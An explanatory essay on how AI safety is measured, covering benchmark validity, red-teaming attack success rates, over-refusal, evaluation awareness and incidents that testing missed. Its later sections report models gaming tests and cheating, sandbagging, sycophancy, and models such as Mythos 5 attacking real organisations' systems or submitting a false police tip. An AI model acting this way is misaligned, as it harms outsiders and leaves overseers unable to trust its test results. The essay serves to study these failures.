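They first reduced each model's capabilities to one number. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The benchmarks covered subjects such as school maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark wouldn't count for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. If *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ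 is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is the sum of *w*ⱼ × *z*ᵢⱼ over all 12 benchmarks.

A single capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results among the chat models, so a model that did well on one capability benchmark usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger models at the time, scored 4.85, and a tiny version of Qwen scored −7.56.

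The second step was to rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and to compare the two orders using Spearman's correlation. The correlation is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With five models, swapping only the top two gives 0.9.

Ren and colleagues used the average correlation among capability benchmarks, 0.675, as their standard for a high correlation. A safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability is hardly distinct from a capability benchmark. MT-Bench, which uses language models to grade how well conversations suit human preferences, had a correlation of 0.787 with capability and 0.798 with the amount of computing used to train the models. For Chatbot Arena, the figures were 0.621 and 0.615. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing"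 for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

But safety improvements that come from greater capability still make people safer. If a newer model gives the pharmacy's customers fewer dangerous answers because it recognises more brand names, the customers are safer, even if the model also got better at algebra. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents. They mainly object that safety researchers achieve little by raising a score that will rise anyway as companies train bigger models, and should work on what won't improve by itself. This seems right as advice on where to spend research money, but it doesn't show that the public is no safer.

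The correlation also matters for public confidence, because a company that reports gains on ten safety benchmarks may in effect be reporting one gain in capability ten times. The same gain would make the model more useful to a criminal, and perhaps none of the ten scores would reflect that.

The correlations are also limited evidence. The models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than 100 times that size, and over such a range almost everything improves together. A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability across that range might still distinguish between two leading models of similar capability. A low correlation is not a sign of quality either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation of about zero.

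### Tests with the same name

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), a larger study, supports part of this finding and raises a more basic problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure. Using two checks from social science, they tested whether benchmarks for the same thing rank models similarly and whether benchmarks for different things rank them less similarly. They dropped eight benchmarks, either because the best models barely outscored the middling ones or because of problems with the answer format.

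Many pairs of safety tests with the same label, whether refusal, bias, or detection of unsafe content, had correlations near or below zero. A customer who wanted the least biased chatbot could therefore get a different answer from each bias benchmark. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are bad. Bias may be several separate things, just as the Apgar score for newborn babies combines five signs that needn't go together. If so, a company that calls its model "less biased" should specify which kind of bias it measured.

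Another study found, as Ren and colleagues did, that scores on some safety tests tracked models' capability. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. This held separately for models from before and after October 2024, so it isn't specific to one generation of models.

The clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy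 as their only bias result when they release a model, so an improvement may mostly show that the new model reads more carefully.

Knowing more can also lower a model's safety score. DecodingTrust-Fair gives a model facts about a person, including race, gender, age and education, and has it predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on how much the predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real income inequality may make predictions that differ more, and so get a worse fairness score.

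Desai and colleagues found that a shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, predicted the correlation between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did. The coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. Two safety tests may therefore agree because both used a language model as the judge.

Tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) ranked the models in nearly opposite orders, as their designers intended. Models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a company could raise its refusal score just by making its model refuse more requests of every kind. Readers need both scores to tell whether a model has become better at distinguishing the two.

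### When two attack success rates can be compared

Whether red teaming results measure safety depends partly on how harm is defined. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of hostile prompts. They argue that the builders' choices of prompts, categories and scoring determine what counts as harm, and that these choices tend to overlook who will use the system and for what. Well-known collections define harm differently. AdvBench counts violations of a model's safety constraints, while HarmBench uses a list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm.

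In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out when attack success rates can support a claim that one system is safer than another. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what the attackers want, what counts as success and the conditions of the attack. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test estimates its own accurately. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, for example, would not show which drug is better. Chouldechova and colleagues found that red-teaming papers often make comparisons of this kind.

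Suppose, for illustration, that four teams test the pharmacy's chatbot on the same day. Every dangerous request has an independent 5% chance of getting a harmful answer. The first team sends 100 dangerous requests once each and judges the answers perfectly, and each of the other teams changes one thing:

| What the team changes | Expected attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Attempts: tries each request ten times and counts any success | 40% |
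| Goals: replaces 30 requests with harmless ones and counts the helpful answers as successes | 33.5% |
| Judge: wrongly flags 10% of the safe answers | 14.5% |

The first two results are for the same chatbot, but a newspaper that had only those results could report that one chatbot was eight times as dangerous as another.

All three differences occur in published research. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The new attack had 392 attempts at each request, while the rival had one. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99^392). Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated unaltered requests 50 times on an older model, set to give highly varied answers, and got a harmful answer to 83% of them. The most successful of 17 specialised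 attacks in another study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeated attempts may explain much of the attacks' apparent sophistication.

The same study of 17 attacks used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

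Errors by the judge are harder to spot. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is on average *t*α + *f*(1 − α). In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, out of 50 harmful and 50 safe answers from each system, the judge catches 38 harmful ones and wrongly flags 8 safe ones from the first, but catches 45 and wrongly flags 15 from the second. Testers therefore need to measure the judge's errors on each system separately, even when they use the same judge for both. Chouldechova and colleagues write that studies rarely do this.

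False alarms distort the measured rate of harm most when harmful answers are rare. If 0.1% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, roughly 11 times the true rate. A model could then look much safer than its rival only because its writing style triggers fewer false alarms.

A test score can depend more on the scoring rule than on the model. METR measures the length of coding task, in hours of human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours when METR counted runs with cheating as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider either number a robust measurement.

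Comparisons are more trustworthy when one tester applies the same procedure to every model. Gray Swan does this in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which also covers prompt injection. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the chance of at least one success across 15 attacks was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If the attacks were independent and equally likely to work, each would have had about a 17% chance of success against Nemotron and a 0.16% chance against Argon. Judge error could not plausibly explain a difference that large. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.5% is too close to Argon's 2.3% to show that either model is safer.

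Even a fair comparison covers only the attacks in the test, and defences that hold against fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, as people do when an inspector is watching. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, which may have happened when GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated strangers after noticing flaws in the UK institute's simulation.

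In September 2025, Anthropic tried to measure directly how Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests affected its behaviour in them. Its researchers found patterns of internal activity that accompanied this recognition, suppressed those patterns, and ran the tests again. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, although generally no more common than in Anthropic's older models. The result is some of the best evidence that recognising tests had improved the model's scores. But the experiment can't show exactly how much, because suppressing part of a model's activity may disturb other things too, and some recognition may survive.

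Models' awareness of being tested has increased since then. In its November 2026 system card, Anthropic reported how often its newest model, Mythos 5.2, treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. An investigator examined the model's internal activity in each test conversation, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

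That objection is strong because the effect can range from negligible to very large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all test conversations, and never in the ones it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of them, its rate in the others is 1%/0.57, or about 1.8%, which is not dramatically worse than the headline figure. If it recognises 90%, the rate in the others is 10%. The calculation assumes that the investigators caught every case of recognition, and that the conversations the model didn't recognise were otherwise similar to the rest. Both assumptions are optimistic, so the true rate in the first case could be higher than 1.8%.

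OpenAI reports the same concern in its cards, with fewer numbers. In September it acknowledged that evaluation awareness limited what its alignment tests could establish about GPT-6 Astra. It also reported that Astra's monitorability was lower than Sol's, which makes awareness harder to detect, because testers often look for it in a model's written reasoning. In November it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

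A model could also hide abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while an outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model recognised the tests and was less inclined to do well, whether or not this was deliberate. Another possible explanation is that the two sets of tests measure different skills, as Desai and colleagues found with many tests that share a name. Researchers could decide between these explanations by repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on the biology tests. If the scores rose once they had suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, sandbagging would be the more likely explanation.

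Anthropic says it wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did this, its awareness of being tested would not distort the results. The difference in a model's behaviour between tests it recognises and tests it doesn't is therefore more informative than the percentage it recognises. A company can measure that difference only with tests realistic enough to fool the model some of the time, or with access to the model's internal activity, which most outside testers do not have.

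### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks count how many questions a model gets right on a single try, which can hide unreliable behaviour. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues measured this effect in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), using questions that most people find easy.

Kelly and colleagues' benchmark has 544 questions in families of four closely related ones. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. For the first question in each family, they looked for tasks that were simple to explain, needed no special knowledge, and would make a failure look absurd. They kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts.

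They then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success within a family was enough, all five scored 100%. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in the family, the average for the five fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the lenient and strict scores was 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable of the 18 models and 80.1 for the least.

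Some of the drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. But the same arithmetic applies to users. A person who asks 50 questions of a model that is right 98% of the time has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and she may not notice the error if she has come to trust the model after the first 30.

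These percentages don't measure performance in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed, which makes the test harder than a random sample of easy questions. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with text. A model that miscounts coffee mugs may still be reliable about medicines. The five models used to choose the questions came from only three companies, so the test may concentrate on the weaknesses of those companies' models. Google built the test and also makes some of the models being ranked.

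The benchmark has some protection against leaked questions because Google has published only about 20% of them. Google reports in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models had made significant progress on the test over the previous six months, and it invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

The pharmacy could easily borrow the design. It could write three more versions of each of its 500 questions, using shop-brand names and spelling mistakes, ask each version four times, and count a question as passed only if all 16 answers were safe. A chatbot with an independent 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time would score 99% on the ordinary test and about 85% on this one. The lower score would look worse in an announcement, although the chatbot would be no more dangerous. But a wide gap between the versions would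 reveal a problem hidden by the average, such as a chatbot that is safe with official names and fails repeatedly with shop brands.

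## Failures that testing missed

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's tests, and users who tried it early had liked it. Four days later, OpenAI started withdrawing it because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

Failures like this one happen to real people and organisations, so there is no question that the conditions were realistic. They are good evidence that testing can miss a fault, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

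### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a ChatGPT update that endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI regards this behaviour as a possible safety problem, partly because people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The fault came from training, which uses reward signals to score a model's answers to prompts and makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If the pharmacy trained its chatbot on ratings, a customer who hoped to hear that two more tablets would be fine might well rate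 a chatbot that agreed above one that told her to stop.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline benchmarks of skills such as maths, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it.

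OpenAI's user trials of GPT-4o were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was partly measuring the same approval it had trained the model to win. Users can rate an answer within seconds, while the harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

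OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, came closest to catching the sycophancy. Some of them reported that this model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh their vague unease against good test results, and it released the update because users in the trial had responded well. It now calls that the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over the testers.

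It is less clear how much weight the testers' unease deserved at the time. As with a red team's result, that depends on how often they are also uneasy about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI doesn't report. If they are uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 60% of good ones, their unease raises the odds of a bad update by only a third. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, too few to estimate either percentage.

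OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A fault that shows up within a weekend is common enough that even a small test would probably have found it if anyone had been looking for flattery.

The company then added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a launch, even when nobody can measure them precisely and the user trial looks good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It promised to announce small updates too, because it had expected this one to be subtle and had not drawn attention to it.

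### Small shares of a very large number

When OpenAI withdrew the update, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, by OpenAI's count. With that many users, even very unusual situations arise constantly. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed possible signs of serious distress in a given week. The Decoder, a news site about AI, converted the percentages into people, using a figure of roughly 800 million weekly users:

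| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. The share of messages about suicide also covers vaguer signs than the share of users does.

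All of these are estimates of people in need, and ChatGPT may have answered most of them well. Estimating how many it failed also requires the share of bad answers in ordinary use, but OpenAI published only the change in that share. It estimates that bad answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% after it introduced a new version of GPT-5 and other safeguards. If 1.2 million people have one such conversation each week and 1% of them now get a bad answer, that would be 12,000 people a week, down from about 34,000 before the improvement. Both numbers would be ten times smaller if the share were 0.1%, and nobody outside the company can tell which share is closer to the truth.

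OpenAI published scores for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new version gave acceptable answers 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go badly, so the 9% failure rate should not be applied to 1.2 million people.

Even the number of people in need is uncertain, because OpenAI's detection software raises some false alarms. These distort a count of rare cases, just as they distort a measured harm rate. Only about 70 in every 100,000 users have signs of psychosis or mania. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise 999 false alarms.

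The clearest evidence of what earlier testing had missed comes from a second test, of difficult conversations about other mental-health emergencies. OpenAI wrote this test after it had released a version of GPT-5 for general use in August. That version gave acceptable answers 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the new version. OpenAI's standard safety tests had not previously covered these emergencies or emotional reliance.

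The improvement is probably smaller than those figures suggest. OpenAI used its own definitions of a good answer both to teach the new version and to grade it, which gives that version an advantage. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable answers in this category from the new version than from GPT-4o. This is a more modest result than the automated scores, but it doesn't contradict them because the clinicians compared the new version with a different model. The clinicians also disagreed about roughly a quarter of the answers, so the remaining harm rate depends partly on who is judging.

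### Conversations longer than the test

Many safety tests consist of single questions, but people sometimes talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI calls long conversations particularly challenging. In a test where users kept asking for instructions for suicide or self-harm, the new version of GPT-5 was safer than the old one and stayed safer as the conversations went on, so the old version's safeguards had evidently weakened with length. OpenAI has since built a test from long conversations based on real situations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them.

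Longer conversations are riskier because they contain more answers that could be harmful and because safeguards can weaken as the conversation continues. If every answer has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 200 answers has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. If weakening safeguards raise the chance to 1% per answer halfway through, the figure is about 67%. A benchmark made up of opening questions would show a harm rate of 0.1% in both cases. The pharmacy's test of 500 single questions had the same limitation.

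### Security tests that reached real organisations

The next group of failures took place during testing itself. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Fortune (2026) reported that this led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and within two days had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems.

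Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, the machines were connected to the internet. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Neither company had noticed, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact. In the most serious case, a model got into a database that held several hundred rows of an organisation's real data.

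The first search also missed an incident. In August, while collecting records for METR, an outside tester, to examine, staff found more test runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It had begun searching only after an accident at a rival company, and it extended the search only after METR's request.

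Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, and said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they met was part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. When researchers replayed its run with clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

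Anthropic saw no sign of misconduct this severe in its pre-release tests. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. When it later simulated one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. A fault this frequent is easy to find once someone sets up the right situation. However, these rates don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the software running the exercise actively tried to provoke bad behaviour and the models lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic doesn't know how often customers create such conditions, but it thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

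A correctly configured test can also affect outsiders. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for the July exercise in which models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises the review that the institute and Anthropic published in October. Investigators repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, but it often acknowledged the risk of harm and continued. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

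### A false tip about a murder

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police through their website for unsolved murders. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages for Anthropic. It wrote as an invented witness who recalled seeing someone matching "the description" near a street named on the page, but the page did not describe a suspect.

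An Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no homicide investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

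Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, disclosed the tip along with several other cases, some of which involved US government websites. In one test, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form instead. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the security incidents and describes their real-world impact as minimal. That seems fair, although the Philadelphia police department's spam filter, not Anthropic, stopped the tip.

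Neither the police nor the organisations in the security incidents had agreed to take part in a test. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, because customers' agents do use the live internet and a simulated one gives a model more clues that it is being tested. In July, Anthropic had called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risk.

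### Why the tests missed them

These failures had four main causes, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | Example | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested for the harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | A test of that harm |
| The harm was too rare to see | Bad answers to suicidal users | Many more conversations, or a deliberate search for risky ones |
| Test conditions were unlike use | Safeguards that weaken in long conversations | Tests as long as real conversations |
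| Managers overruled a warning | The GPT-4o update | Authority to stop a release on weak evidence |

Some failures have more than one cause. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and also overruled its testers. The false tip came from a gap in the instructions, and nobody noticed it for more than two months because nobody was watching for that kind of mistake.

Running more prompts of the same kind helps only with rare harms, and the number of prompts needed soon becomes large. About 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain possible signs of suicidal thoughts. If 1% of the answers to those messages were bad, there would be five bad answers per million messages overall. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 600,000 answers, all of them harmless, to rule out a higher rate. OpenAI therefore deliberately collects difficult conversations, which are useful for comparing models but can't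 be used to estimate how often things go wrong in real life.

Better tests are less help when a developer overrules a warning, because the existing tests had already produced it. For example, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure and stop. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, but now considers leaving out the practice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

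Both companies gave more weight to a clear preference among people who tried the model than to a faint sign of trouble. Neither decision was absurd, since most faint signs probably come to nothing and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. But usability is easier to notice than a small change in an alignment score, so a company that weighs each by how important it seems at the time will tend to favour the more pleasant model.

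### What incident reports leave out

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, so it covers only what they noticed and chose to publish. An AI expert interviewed by Reuters suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed (Mint, *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*). In October 2026, the US government announced that AI companies must notify anyone affected by a security incident involving their models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). This requirement should make companies less likely to conceal incidents they know about, but they still can't report those they haven't noticed.

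Public databases have these gaps too. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, lists three organisations and incidents between April and July. It omits the January intrusion, which Anthropic disclosed eight days later. Entry counts would also be a poor way to compare companies' safety, because a company that searched 481 million records and published what it found would look worse than one that never searched.

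A count of failures means little without the number of occasions on which the system could have failed. The first three Anthropic incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The fourth incident brought the total to seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the records in the larger search. Neither figure measures how often customers are harmed, because the first covers only tests in which the model might have had internet access, and the second includes enormous numbers of records in which it had no reason or opportunity to attack anyone. For most incidents outside the companies, nobody publishes a total against which to compare the failures.

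Incident reports also cannot establish that a system caused the harm that followed its use. OpenAI's figures include people who would have been in distress even without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. To isolate its effect, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without it.

Failures that testing prevented usually leave no public record, though OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare exception. Suppose one company's tests catch nine of the ten serious faults in its model, while another company's tests miss the only serious fault in its model. The public sees one failure from each company and cannot tell that the first company's tests prevented nine others.

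## Trials of whether people benefit

An AI system can be capable and safe without doing the public any good. Suppose the pharmacy has fixed every fault its tests revealed, and its chatbot knows more about medicines than most pharmacists and almost never gives a harmful answer. Customers may still be no better off, because they already had the leaflet in the box, a search engine and a pharmacist behind the counter. If 97 in 100 customers take their medicine correctly after using the chatbot, and 97 in 100 did so before it existed, it hasn't helped them do so. If 98 in 100 did so before, it has made things worse, perhaps because people who used to ask the pharmacist now type half a question and give up.

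Evidence that people benefit from a system requires a comparison with life without it, real users, outcomes those users care about, and a count of who gains and who loses. Benchmarks provide little of this. Most compare one model with another, and even those that include a human score rarely show what an ordinary customer would have done without the system. The benchmark's author decides what each question contains, but a real customer may forget to mention that they are taking a cold remedy. Scoring rewards a correct answer whether or not anybody would have understood it and acted on it. A single average can't show that a chatbot helps younger customers but confuses older ones.

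Randomised trials can fill most of these gaps. Researchers randomly assign people to get the system or do without it, so the two groups are alike on average in every other respect. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of the average gain per person. How useful that estimate is depends on who took part and what the researchers measured.

### People using a medical chatbot

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led the trial closest to the pharmacy's situation, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Three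 doctors had agreed on the best course for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

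The transcripts show problems both in what participants told the models and in how they used the answers. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants, who often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete. The models made an average of 2.21 suggestions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed in the end, 38.7% were correct, so people could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

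Bean and colleagues then checked whether ordinary tests would have predicted these failures. They picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark that uses questions from medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the pass mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The researchers also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Across scenarios, their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to people's scores, and their scores for choosing a course of action were weakly related.

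The participants weren't ill, and somebody with real chest pain might describe it more carefully than a volunteer paid £2.25. The scoring behind the 94.9% figure was also lenient, since a model needed only one match with the doctors' list. Even without a user, the models were wrong more than two-fifths of the time about where to seek care, which probably matters more to a sick person. Perfect communication would therefore still have left many people with the wrong advice. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be much better at drawing out missing symptoms. But a higher MedQA score wouldn't show that, because MedQA scores didn't predict the problem.

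### Doctors, records and simulated patients

Doctors can also fail to benefit from AI help. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model performed strongly alone. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for radiologists, who read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

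Microsoft's study of October 2026, published in *Science*, resembles the part of the Oxford trial in which the models worked without users. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts with a short description of a case, asks questions, orders tests and settles on a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the scores:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
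|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

These are large differences, and the test is more realistic than an exam because the system had to decide what to ask. The system also chose tests that would have cost a third to a half as much as the physicians' tests. But a second AI system answered its questions from existing records. If a record lacked a test result, that second system could generate an artificial one, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026). The diagnoses used as correct answers were also sometimes doubtful, since clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected the diagnosis in 13.

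The comparison with physicians is also narrow. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the physicians in the study worked alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult. Much of the system's accuracy came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the journal cases, and Microsoft's additions raised that by about four percentage points.

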